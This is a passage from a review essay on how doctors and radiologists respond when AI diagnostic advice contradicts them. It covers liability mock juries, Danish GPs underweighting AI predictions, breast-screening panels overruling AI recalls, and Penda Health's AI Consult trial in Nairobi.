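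Jurors were more lenient toward the radiologist when they knew how often the AI was wrong. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, 50% of jurors sided with the patient, compared with 34% of those told how often the AI's negative results were mistaken. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein says the error rates clearly reduced perceived liability.

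A follow-up experiment from March 2026 is more relevant to second-opinion workflows. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) adds that the patient received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI's warning, and in the other, both before and after it. Nearly 75% of jurors found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after one reading, compared with 53% after two.

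Experts may therefore be legally safer keeping an answer that the AI contradicts if they judged the case before seeing the AI's output and then looked again. The protection was only partial, since more than half of the jurors still blamed the radiologist who did this. The two versions differed in the number of readings and in whether the first came before the AI's warning, so the experiment doesn't show which difference persuaded jurors.

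In all of these disagreements, the AI found something the radiologist had missed. A radiologist worried about liability would probably accept such a warning, or at least order another test. In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, Bettelheim (2026) reports Bernstein's concern that this could lead to unnecessary follow-up scans. If the radiologist had reported an abnormality and the AI called the scan normal, the same worry would be a reason to keep the first answer, because withdrawing a correct finding could leave a disease untreated.

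The veterinary radiologists and the 12 dermatologists did revise their judgments more readily towards disease than away from it. Fear of liability could explain this, but so could a clinician's wish to avoid missing a disease.

Liability can also discourage doctors from accepting advice. Bettelheim cites researchers at Johns Hopkins University who found that people consistently viewed physicians as more liable than the companies selling the AI or the health systems adopting it. A doctor who replaces a correct diagnosis with the AI's wrong one may therefore still carry most of the blame, and the record will show that the first answer was right. Neither of the two mock-jury experiments included such a case, but jurors might be sympathetic. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* reports that earlier experiments by Tobia and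 colleagues found potential jurors surprisingly favourable to the use of AI in precision medicine.

All of this evidence is about how the public assigns blame for a fictional mistake. It does not show that doctors know what jurors think, or that they change their diagnoses because of it.

### Dividing responsibility between doctor and AI

A randomised trial comes closer to testing how responsibility affects revision. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, analysed results from 96 licensed physicians in China, 24 in each of four groups. The physicians diagnosed ten written cases, rated their confidence, and then saw a diagnosis and reasoning from the language model GPT-5.2. They could revise if the two diagnoses differed.

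Before starting, one group read that physicians were fully responsible for the diagnosis, and another read that physicians and the AI's developers shared responsibility equally. A third group, with "dynamic" responsibility, saw on-screen reminders of accountability when the physician and the AI disagreed. A control group read nothing about how responsibility was divided.

| Responsibility | Final accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 to 1) |
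|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Full | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic | 71.7% | 0.040 |

If fear of blame makes physicians cling to their first answers, those told they were fully responsible should have been less willing to accept good advice, and so less accurate. Their accuracy was almost identical to the control group's, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 9 points lower to 10 points higher, so the trial could have missed a moderate effect. Physicians may also assume they are fully responsible for a diagnosis anyway, in which case they learned nothing new from the statement.

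Physicians who shared responsibility equally revised more often than those with full responsibility, which is consistent with blame discouraging revision. But their revisions do not seem to have helped. The groups' first answers were about equally accurate, yet the equal-responsibility group's final accuracy was 9.6 points below the control group's. That difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), but the larger gap between their confidence and accuracy was. Liu and Wu suggest that these physicians left some of the checking to the AI. If so, sharing responsibility may make physicians less motivated to examine the advice as well as less motivated to defend their first answer.

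The dynamic group revised about as often as the equal-responsibility group and was 12.5 points more accurate than the control group (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). The timing of the reminder may explain this result better than the division of responsibility. A message that appears when two diagnoses conflict draws the physician's attention to cases that deserve another look, and might work even if it did not mention responsibility.

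Liu and Wu probably calculated the dynamic group's gap of only 0.04 between confidence and accuracy by comparing average confidence with average accuracy. If they had measured the gap case by case, a physician who got more than a quarter of cases wrong could have achieved 0.04 only by having almost no confidence in the wrong answers and almost complete confidence in the right ones. Comparing averages does not show whether physicians could tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

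### Has anyone measured self-justification?

None of these studies measured whether experts kept a diagnosis to avoid admitting an error. Jussupow and colleagues inferred self-justification from physicians' spoken reasoning, and Liu and Wu acknowledge that they did not measure how responsible their physicians felt. Almog showed that an audience makes people switch less, but his participants were online workers.

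The survey *Identity Threats as a Reason for Resistance to Artificial Intelligence* found that medical students and professionals who saw AI as a threat to their professional identity were more resistant to it. That threat concerned AI's effect on the profession, however, and people who resist the technology may still be willing to correct a particular diagnosis.

A better test would adapt Almog's design for practising clinicians. Researchers could have them diagnose the same cases with the same AI, and randomly vary whether colleagues would see both their first and revised answers. If clinicians revised less when colleagues could see both, concern for their reputation would be the likely reason. Private self-justification is harder to isolate because, like anchoring, it should persist when nobody is watching. Researchers could compare how firmly clinicians defend their own answers with how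 firmly they defend a colleague's. This comparison would help more if researchers also asked how uncomfortable each disagreement made them.

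## How much of the resistance comes from the adviser being an AI?

An expert with a reputation to protect might resist correction from anyone. Experts may also discount advice because it came from a machine, which researchers call algorithm aversion. (Preferring a machine's advice to a person's is called algorithm appreciation.) A low revision rate does not by itself show aversion, because people also underuse advice from one another, as Yaniv's students did. To measure the effect of the source, researchers have to keep the accuracy and timing of the advice the same and change only its apparent source.

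### A dipstick and an AI with the same accuracy

Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, made such a comparison among 372 family doctors from about a fifth of Denmark's primary care clinics. Each doctor read six descriptions of patients who might have a urinary tract infection. Antibiotics help only if bacteria are the cause, but a laboratory culture takes two to four days to confirm that, so doctors usually have to decide without it. For each patient, the doctors estimated the probability of an infection and said whether they would prescribe antibiotics. They then saw a positive or negative result and answered both questions again.

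One group received the result from a urine dipstick, a test strip that family doctors use routinely. The other received it from a hypothetical AI tool that predicts the laboratory result from the patient's records and the current dipstick reading. Both groups read that their test was positive in 80% of infected patients (its sensitivity) and negative in 60% of uninfected patients (its specificity). The researchers chose at random whether each result was positive or negative.

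Dipstick results changed the doctors' estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points. AI predictions changed them by 7.6 points less, or 41% less.

Much of this gap comes from doctors who hardly used the AI. Huang and colleagues counted a doctor as a non-adopter if the doctor's estimate changed by less than three points for at least four of the six patients. By that definition, 34.1% of doctors in the AI group were non-adopters, compared with 6.7% in the dipstick group. If non-adopters had not changed their estimates at all and everyone else had changed theirs equally in both groups, the AI group's average change would have been about 29% smaller than the dipstick group's. The rest of the 41% must come mainly from doctors who used the AI but changed their estimates less.

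Before the experiment, the doctors estimated the dipstick's sensitivity at 76% and its specificity at 50% on average. Both figures are slightly below the values the researchers stated, so the doctors do not seem to have thought the dipstick was better than they were told. The gap was almost the same among doctors whose own estimates were below the stated values, even though the AI should have looked to them like an improvement on the dipstick they knew.

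### What the doctors should have concluded

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, gives the correct answer for any starting estimate. In a group of 200 patients, half of them infected, the probability of infection before the test is 50%. The test is positive in 80 of the infected patients and 40 of the uninfected ones. Of these 120 patients, 80 are infected, so a positive result should raise the estimate to 67%. The other 80 patients test negative, and 20 of them are infected, so a negative result should lower the estimate to 25%.

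For other starting estimates it is easier to use odds, the probability of infection divided by the probability of no infection:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the result is in infected patients than in uninfected ones. It is 0.8 / 0.4 = 2 for a positive result and 0.2 / 0.6 = 1/3 for a negative one. The negative result is stronger evidence because it divides the odds by three, while a positive result only doubles them.

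Huang and colleagues measured how fully doctors used each result by estimating a coefficient β that multiplies the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. A β of 1 matches Bayes' rule, and a β of 0 means the result had no effect. For the dipstick, β was 1.07 after positive results and 1.12 after negative ones. For the AI, it was 0.87 and 0.55. The table applies these coefficients to a doctor who starts at 50%.

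| Result | Correct estimate | Estimate after a dipstick result | Estimate after an AI prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 67% | 68% | 65% |
| Negative | 25% | 23% | 35% |

Doctors used the dipstick almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires, and positive AI predictions nearly as well. Their large error was in responding to negative AI predictions, after which they lowered their estimates by about 15 points instead of 25. When Huang and colleagues excluded doctors who didn't use the AI, the rest responded equally strongly to positive results from the dipstick and the AI, but still gave negative AI predictions too little weight.

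This affected treatment. After a negative result, doctors in the AI group were 15 percentage points less likely than those in the dipstick group to withdraw a prescription they had planned (p = 0.037). After a positive result, both groups were about equally likely to start one. Doctors often favour treatment when they fear missing a disease, but this general caution cannot explain the difference, because the dipstick group fully accepted negative results.

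Huang and colleagues think that doctors had learned a rule for interpreting the dipstick but not for the AI. Medical schools teach the mnemonic "SnNout", which means that a negative result from a highly sensitive test rules a condition out, and Danish doctors learn to use this part of the dipstick that way. Doctors in the AI group saw the same percentages, but they shifted their judgments about equally in either direction, as if positive and negative predictions were equally informative.

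Alternatively, doctors may have understood the negative prediction but not wanted to rely on an unfamiliar tool to rule out an infection. Huang and colleagues reply that such caution should make doctors respond less to negative predictions than to positive ones, but that the two responses were nearly identical in size (0.61 and 0.60 on the log-odds scale). This does not rule out caution, because the negative prediction warranted a response of 1.10, and doctors who cautiously discounted it by a little under half would have produced the same figures.

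### Why a third of doctors ignored the AI

After the six cases, the doctors explained in their own words what they had considered in deciding whether to use the result. Those who mentioned the tool's accuracy, or its use of more data than they had, were more likely to be adopters, while those who mentioned distrust ("I don't trust AI yet," one wrote) or a lack of transparency were less likely to be.

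None of the doctors mentioned liability. Malpractice suits are very rare in Denmark, and the country compensates injured patients without blaming individual doctors. Fear of lawsuits, which many American radiologists have, is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, although people do not always state, or know, their reasons.

Non-adopters do not seem to have been worse doctors. Huang and colleagues linked the answers to national records and found no meaningful relationship between using the AI and the clinic's antibiotic prescribing, adherence to guidelines or rate of avoidable hospital admissions. Neither the doctor's age nor familiarity with generative AI predicted adoption. Adopters tended to work in clinics that held more consultations by email and video and fewer by phone, which suggests general habits with technology matter more than clinical skill.

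The doctors used the tool for only six patients and never learned whether its predictions were right. Experience with a real tool could reduce their scepticism, or confirm it if the tool performed badly.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and give advice too much weight by counting the same evidence twice. If an AI used a dipstick reading to make its prediction, the reading and the prediction together provide less evidence than two independent results would. Treating such overlapping signals as independent is called correlation neglect.

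The second part of the Danish experiment tested this with three more patients, all with weak symptoms. The doctors now saw a dipstick result and an AI prediction, which always agreed. One group read that the AI had already used the dipstick result and saw a reminder of this on every screen, while another group read that the AI had not used it.

For doctors who had used the AI in the first part, a positive result from the AI still had a likelihood ratio of 2, and the added dipstick had a ratio of 1.4. If the two are independent, the ratios multiply to 2.8, and a doctor who starts at 50% should move to 74%. If the AI has already made full use of the dipstick, the doctor should move only to 67%.

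If all the doctors in this part had reasoned correctly, they would have changed their estimates by an average of 7.3 points less when the signals overlapped. Instead, they changed them by almost the same amount whether or not the signals overlapped, and the 95% confidence interval rules out a reduction of more than 3.0 points. The result was similar when Huang and colleagues excluded the doctors who had ignored the AI earlier, so it isn't explained by some doctors looking only at the dipstick.

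Doctors also prescribed antibiotics almost twice as often when they saw a positive dipstick result next to a positive AI prediction that already included it as they did for similar patients when they saw the AI prediction alone. The size of the increase is uncertain because the starting rate was low and the two situations came from different parts of the experiment. More than three-quarters of the doctors said it was important to see the dipstick result separately. Showing doctors the data behind an AI's prediction may make the tool more transparent but also encourage them to count those data twice.

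This experiment also makes it less likely that the 41% gap arose because doctors sensibly discounted repeated information. Doctors in the AI group might have given the tool's prediction less weight than a fresh urine test because they thought it partly repeated what they already knew, such as the patient's age and other illnesses. But doctors who failed to discount an overlap when an on-screen message reminded them of it are unlikely to have discounted one that nobody had mentioned.

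### Overlap between a radiologist and an AI

Overlap is greater in radiology, where the expert and the AI usually examine the same image. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied its effects with 227 radiologists, who estimated the probability of abnormalities on chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimates. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. Yu and colleagues' finding that experience does not predict who benefits from AI comes from the same experiment.

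The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists, and an ideal combination of its estimates and the radiologists' own would have been more accurate still. When radiologists saw the AI's estimates, the average distance between their estimates and the AI's fell by 18%, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Their accuracy improved when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and fell when the AI was uncertain.

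To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues compared radiologists' estimates for the same X-ray with and without the AI. Thirty-three of the radiologists gave these estimates in separate sessions at least two weeks apart. Another 35 judged all their cases without the AI first and then with it, much as in a second-opinion workflow. The researchers fitted the model

log odds with AI = b × log likelihood ratio of the AI's estimate + d × log odds without AI

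in which b and d should both be 1 for someone who combines the two sources correctly. The best-fitting version gave b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence far less weight than their own. In this version, radiologists also ignore the overlap between the two. The researchers tested versions without that second error, and they fitted the data much less well.

Someone who only underweights the AI moves in the right direction but not far enough, so seeing its advice cannot make their decisions worse, whereas someone who ignores the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own can move in the wrong direction. Suppose an abnormality is present on 10% of X-rays, and a radiologist who notices a faint shadow puts the probability at 40%. The AI has detected the same shadow and nothing else, and estimates 30%. The radiologist should stay near 40% or go down slightly. But 30%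 is three times the usual rate, so it looks like further evidence of disease. If the radiologist treated it as independent and gave it full weight, they would go up to 72%. With a weight of 0.26 on the AI's evidence and full weight on their own, they would go up to about 49%.

In this example, giving the AI too little weight limits the damage from double counting. Persuading radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore make some decisions worse unless they also learned how much of its evidence they had already used. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a theoretical paper, reaches the compatible conclusion that extra information can harm a decision-maker who ignores its correlation with what they already know, although it never harms a perfectly rational one on average. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the radiologist alone or to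 the AI alone unless such mistakes can be corrected.

The low weight of 0.26 is weaker evidence of algorithm aversion than it may appear, because nobody gave these radiologists the same estimates under a colleague's name. They might have discounted a human adviser just as much. Also, only 16% of them thought the tool was inaccurate, and only 13% thought it was unlikely to help in practice. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* also found that participants gave an AI too little weight relative to their own assessments, so the tendency is not specific to radiologists.

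### The same advice with a human or AI label

Changing the stated source of advice tests more directly whether doctors object to AI. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice. Human experts had prepared all of the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. The advice was accurate for six of the X-rays and inaccurate for two.

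Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when it carried the AI label. The label lowered their ratings about half as much as inaccurate advice did. The other physicians' ratings did not differ significantly by label. But the label did not significantly affect either group's diagnostic accuracy, and both groups did much worse with inaccurate advice regardless of the label. Radiologists can evidently rate AI advice lower and still follow it. The estimates are imprecise, so the label could still have had a moderate effect on diagnoses. The advice also arrived with the X-ray, so the experiment does not show how radiologists would respond to AI advice that contradicted a judgment they had already made.

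A more recent randomised study also found little effect of the label. According to the news report *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists, and adopted the recommendations at nearly identical rates whichever source they believed they came from. But doctors usually seek a consultation because they want help, so they may be more open to such advice than to an uninvited correction.

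The stated source of health advice has had a small but detectable effect on people judging the advice for someone else. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, participants read advice attributed to a human nurse, an AI nurse or ChatGPT. In one part of the study, the stated source accounted for about 3% of the variation in how credible they found the advice and 1% in whether they thought the person should take it.

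Doctors may also have become less averse to AI since 2021. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), more than 80% of US physicians said they used AI professionally, double the share in 2023. But most of this use is for documentation and summaries, which require less trust than a diagnosis. AI was also already widespread when the Danish doctors took part in late 2025. More than 80% of them knew about generative AI, but this did not make them more likely to use the diagnostic tool.

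The Danish result and the label experiments are compatible because they compare AI with different things. Huang and colleagues compared AI with a dipstick, a laboratory-style test that doctors had used for years, while the label experiments compared it with a human adviser. Doctors could trust a dipstick more than an AI and still trust an AI about as much as a colleague.

Whether doctors can check the advice may matter as well. Gaube and colleagues' participants could check it against the X-ray in front of them. The Danish doctors saw only "positive" or "negative" and had no way to check how the tool had reached its answer, and many of the sceptics complained about this. No study has varied both the source of the advice and whether doctors can check it, so this explanation is untested.

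### How much the source explains

In the Danish experiment, whether the result came from an AI or a dipstick explains essentially all of the under-reaction. Both groups recorded an estimate and a treatment decision before they saw any result, so the order of events cannot account for the gap between them. The dipstick group then revised as much as Bayes' rule required. If recording a judgment had been enough to make doctors cling to it, the dipstick group should have under-reacted too. The AI group still changed nearly 60% as much as the dipstick group.

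"Source" here covers more than whether the adviser was an AI, because the tool was also new, hypothetical and opaque, while the dipstick was familiar and physical. A new blood test with the same accuracy might have met some of the same resistance. In the label experiments, doctors treated advice much the same whether it was attributed to an AI or a person, which suggests that much of the gap may come from unfamiliarity or from having nothing to check.

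The dipstick group's willingness to revise may not extend to every second opinion either. A dipstick result is new evidence about the patient, so a doctor can accept it without admitting a mistake. When an AI finds a nodule on a scan that a radiologist has just reported as normal, it has used the same image. Accepting its answer means admitting to having missed a visible nodule, so the radiologist has more reason to defend the first reading than the Danish doctors had to defend their estimates.

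## What happens to AI second opinions in working services?

In a working service, the person who decides whether to accept an AI's advice is often not the person it contradicts. The most detailed evidence comes from breast screening, because many programmes already have a procedure for when two readers disagree, and an AI can replace one of the readers.

The United Kingdom's programme invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram every three years. Two readers examine each woman's images and decide whether to recall her for further tests, a practice called double reading. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, in which further readers make the final decision. Some centres also arbitrate every recall on which both readers agree.

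### AI recalls in arbitration

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested the effect of replacing the second reader with an AI. They used old mammograms of 50,000 women from two London centres and left out about 4,400, mostly because the AI could not process the images. The study's human arm kept both readers' original decisions. The AI arm kept the first reader's decision and replaced the second reader with Google software that draws boxes around suspicious areas. Where a centre's rules called for arbitration, two of 22 participating readers decided together whether to recall the woman. The pairs arbitrated 8,732 cases across both arms.

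Because the mammograms were years old, the researchers knew which women had developed cancer within 39 months. Of these 723 women, 352 had their cancer found at the original screening, 136 before the next appointment (interval cancers), and 235 at the next screening round. For each type of cancer, the table gives the share of women whom at least one reader wanted to recall before arbitration, and the share whom the service would have recalled after it. The last row gives the specificity, the share of women without cancer who would not have been recalled.

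| | Human arm: before | Human arm: after | AI arm: before | AI arm: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next round | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

These percentages imply that the AI arm had picked out about 73 more of the later cancers than the human arm before arbitration. After arbitration, the difference was about ten. But arbitration also served its purpose, raising specificity in the AI arm from 88.2% to 96.8% and sparing almost 3,900 women an unnecessary recall.

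The pairs overruled the AI on 93 women whom it had correctly recalled, 80 of whom had one of the later cancers. The AI had recalled about 105 women with later cancers, so the pairs overruled roughly 76% of those recalls. They overruled nearly the same share, 74%, of its recalls of women who stayed free of cancer (2,307 of 3,124), so they do not seem to have been able to tell its correct warnings about later cancers from its false alarms. For cancers that the original readers had found, the pairs overruled only about 4% of the AI's recalls.

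Some of the 93 rejections were reasonable. Experts had marked the site of the cancer for 84 of the women, and in 36 of these the AI had boxed the wrong place. A reader who examined such a box and found healthy tissue had little reason to recall the woman. In 24 cases the AI had boxed only the cancer, and in 20 it had boxed the cancer and at least one other area. The other four women had more than one cancer, and the AI had found one of them. Of all the women whose cancers were found later, the AI flagged 27% to 29% but boxed the right place for only 15% to 16%, so about half of its apparent early detections would not have led a reader to the tumour.

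The readers also had information that the AI lacked. Three-quarters of the 93 women had mammograms from an earlier round, compared with half of all the women in the AI arm who went to arbitration. A spot that has not changed in three years is usually harmless, but the software did not analyse earlier images. In a survey after the study, 12 of 21 readers said they thought the AI was unreliable for women with earlier mammograms. The software gave no reasons or confidence score, so a reader could not tell whether it had detected something subtle or flagged a spot that had not changed since an earlier mammogram.

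The pairs were reviewing a disagreement between the AI and a reader from years before, and had no recorded judgment of their own to defend, so none of this is evidence that experts cling to their own answers. The study shows how a human panel responds when an AI disagrees with another reader. The pairs looked at the mammograms before they saw the AI's boxes, so they may have formed a private impression first, as Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's students seem to have done when they knew which food they were judging. But the pairs saw the first reader's opinion and the AI's boxes at the same time, so the reader's opinion didn't have the advantage of coming first.

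### Do panels treat a colleague's warning differently?

Panels discard correct warnings from people too. In the human arm, arbitration removed about 60% of the recalls of women later diagnosed with cancer, compared with 75% in the AI arm. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) found that radiologists in a Swiss programme had noted an abnormality at screening in 26.1% of the women who later had an interval cancer, but after a consensus discussion only 13.5% had further investigation.

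In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial, two radiologists and an AI each read the mammograms of about 55,000 women, and a consensus panel discussed every case that any of the three had flagged. A 2025 analysis by Dembrower and colleagues examined the cases with only one flag. When the flag came from a radiologist, the panel recalled 14.2% of the women (263 of 1,858) for further tests. When it came from the AI, the panel recalled 4.6% (86 of 1,886). Yet 22% of the women recalled on the AI's flag had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those recalled on a radiologist's.

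The panel evidently needed more convincing to recall a woman flagged by the AI than one flagged by a radiologist. It is less clear how many cancers the panel missed as a result. If it accepted only the AI's most obvious findings, a high share of those recalls would turn out to be cancer even if nearly all of the hundreds of flags it rejected were false. Researchers would need to follow the women who were not recalled, as Warren and colleagues did, to find out whether the panel should have accepted more. Still, the difference in cancer yield is so large that the panel could probably have found more cancers with the same number of recalls by accepting a few more of the AI's flags and a few fewer of the radiologists'.

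### Warnings in live screening

Two other services have used AI warnings in routine work, and their acceptance rates were very different. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (2023) describes a Hungarian service that added an AI after double reading. Across three phases, the AI flagged about 2,600 mammograms for an extra review. The reviews led to 70 more recalls and found 24 more cancers.

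*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) describes a German programme whose software included a "safety net". If a radiologist was about to pass a mammogram that the AI rated highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again. This is a second opinion in the strict sense, because it reaches the person who has just made the judgment. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077 (48%). The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, although the other radiologist reading the mammogram might have caught some of those cancers anyway.

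| | Who considered the AI's warning | Warnings | Women recalled | Cancers among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | A consensus panel, when neither radiologist had flagged the case | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| Hungary | Reviewers, after double reading | about 2,600 | 70 (2.7%) | 24 (34%) |
| Germany | The radiologist reading the case | 2,233 | 541 (24%) | 204 (38%) |

The German software was much more selective, which probably explains much of the difference. Its safety net flagged 1.5% of examinations, while the Hungarian AI flagged between 7% and 11%. At least one in eleven of the German alerts concerned a woman with cancer. In the other two services, the known figure is about one in a hundred. A radiologist who accepts half of the German alerts and a panel that accepts one in forty Hungarian flags may therefore be equally open to persuasion.

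The German alert also reached the radiologist while the case was still open, so looking again took little effort. None of the three services varied the timing while keeping the alerts the same, so nobody knows how much the timing mattered.

German radiologists were less willing to accept the AI's judgment that an examination was normal. In the group that used the AI, 8,032 examinations went to a consensus conference even though the AI had tagged them as normal. These led to 1,905 recalls, which found 20 cancers, or about one for every 95 recalls. The Danish family doctors also gave an AI's negative results too little weight. But a screening service cannot simply accept every "normal" tag, because those 20 women had cancer.

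### A history of false marks

Breast radiologists had learned to disregard software long before these studies. Earlier computer-aided detection programs marked suspicious areas of a mammogram, usually for the radiologist to check after reading it unaided. In 2012, Nishikawa and colleagues tested such a program on cancers that radiologists had missed in practice. Radiologists in the experiment failed to recognise a correct prompt for 71% of the missed cancers.

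The number of false marks helps explain why. According to Warren and colleagues, an earlier British study of computer-aided detection found 1.59 false marks per woman. That is about 1,590 false marks per 1,000 women, among whom this kind of screening finds about eight cancers. A reader who glanced at each mark and dismissed it would nearly always be right, and would get little practice at noticing a mark that did show a cancer.

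Google's AI averaged 0.12 false boxes per woman without cancer. But when it had correctly recalled a woman and the pair overruled it, the average was 1.27, not far below the older software's rate. Warren and colleagues suspect that these extra boxes distracted the readers. It's also possible that these mammograms are harder for both the AI and the readers.

### Three departments in one hospital

Experts may keep dismissing AI software even when it improves. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina spent ten months observing 40 radiologists at a large US teaching hospital and recorded more than 1,000 diagnoses. Three departments used AI to help diagnose lung cancer, diagnose breast cancer and assess bone age in children with delayed growth. In all three, radiologists formed their own judgment before opening the AI's result,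 which came without an explanation. The result differed from their judgment in most of the cases the researchers saw.

Only the lung department regularly used the advice. Its radiologists were looking for small nodules in CT scans, which consist of many thin slices. When the AI marked a spot they had not reported, they zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring slices, changed the contrast and compared older scans. One radiologist examined three unexpected marks, accepted two and rejected the third. Another put a case aside when the AI was down. She was reluctant to finish it without the result, though she did, because the software occasionally found a real nodule she had missed.

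Breast radiologists looked briefly at the area the AI had marked and usually dismissed it. They read images from more than 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each. "It's not worth my time to evaluate it," one said. They also disregarded the AI when it did not mark an area that worried them, because they did not feel able to cancel a biopsy on that basis. In one such case, a colleague judged the area benign after more imaging. The AI may have been right, but the researchers could not confirm this without following the patient for longer.

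The bone-age department was enthusiastic about its AI software at first, and published tests had shown that it agreed with specialists on whether a child's bone age was normal in more than 95% of cases. Radiologists there compared a single X-ray of the child's hand with standard images in a textbook. The stand
images are a year apart in age, but the AI gave its answers in years and months, and nobody could explain how it reached them. One radiologist put a boy's bone age between eight and nine, while the AI's figure was close to ten. She compared the X-ray with the textbook again, found nothing new and kept her answer.

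Radiologists in all three departments made their own judgment before seeing the AI's, and none of the tools explained its results, so neither factor can explain why the lung radiologists differed. Lebovitz and colleagues also found similar attitudes to AI in each department, and junior and senior radiologists used the tools in similar ways. They suggest that the departments differed in whether the AI could reduce the radiologists' uncertainty, how much time the radiologists had, and how many ways they had to examine the evidence. A CT scan, for example, gives a radiologist much more to check than an X-ray of a hand.

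These suggestions fit the idea that doctors use advice more when they can check it, but three departments are too few to tell which explanation is right. The breast radiologists had less time, a different kind of image and a tool that marked many harmless spots. The researchers did not measure how often each AI was right when it disagreed with the doctor, so the breast radiologists may have been correct to ignore their tool.

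### Clinics in Nairobi where clinicians did respond

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has gone furthest in making clinicians respond to AI advice. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. Michigan Public (2026) describes how one clinical officer, Njeri, referred a child with a heart defect to a specialist after the AI checked her work. She said she would have missed the defect on any other day.

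Penda's first version of the tool, introduced in 2024, gave advice only when clinicians asked for it. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that its use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. Clinicians tended to consult it on unclear cases and skip it on ones that looked familiar. A clinician who is confidently wrong will not ask for help under such a system, so Obong'o and colleagues recommend alternatives. Penda's own review also found many instances in which clinicians did not act on correct advice they had asked for.

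The second version, also called AI Consult, used the language model GPT-4o and ran in the background of every visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) explains how Penda decided when the AI should intervene. The developers first considered checking a clinician's decisions when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, though, the clinician had often told the patient what would happen next and was uncomfortable taking this back, so the developers had the AI check each part of the record as soon as the clinician finished typing it and moved on.

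A green tick meant the AI had found no problem. A yellow bell meant a moderate concern, which the clinician could open or ignore. A red alert meant a serious concern and produced a pop-up that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing, though they could still leave the decision unchanged. The clinician made a provisional judgment and received a second opinion within seconds, several times in each visit.

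Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits in early 2025, and 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 of them without knowing which clinicians had the AI. In the main study period, the AI group made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply diagnostic error rates of about 29% with the AI and 35% without it, and treatment error rates of about 49% with it and 57% without. The reductions were larger in visits with at least one red alert, at 32% for diagnosis and 18% for treatment, as one would expect if the alerts were responsible.

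Clinicians did not respond this well at first. In the opening month, the reductions were only 6% for diagnosis and 4% for treatment, and chance could explain both. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red warning unresolved. For comparison, it also ran the AI for clinicians without access, with its warnings hidden. Initially the share was 35% to 40% in both groups, so clinicians who saw the warnings were hardly more likely to fix the problem than those who did not. Later it fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other.

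In the meantime, engineers had reduced the AI's average response time to less than three seconds, after finding that slow answers arrived too late to be useful. They had also adjusted the thresholds so that the AI raised fewer unhelpful alerts. Some clinicians had been writing their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, so Penda coached them to write during the visit. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and discussed cases in which an alert had improved a patient's care. Managers also told clinicians how often they left red warnings unresolved and how they ranked against their peers, which surprised many of them.

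Penda made these changes at around the same time, so it is unclear from the study which of them worked. In Almog's experiment, freelancers switched to an AI's answer less often when an evaluator could see them do it. Penda's managers were also watching, but they praised clinicians who acted on the alerts. Being observed may discourage people from revising their decisions when they expect to look incompetent, but encourage them when their employer treats revision as good practice. The clinicians who ignored the most alerts improved only temporarily.

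Some of the improvement may have been more in the notes than in the care. A clinician could clear a red warning by writing a fuller record, and the physicians who rated the visits saw only the record. The largest reduction, 32%, was in errors of history-taking, where good care and good documentation are hardest to tell apart. Pairs of physicians rating the same visit agreed only moderately on whether it contained an error. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

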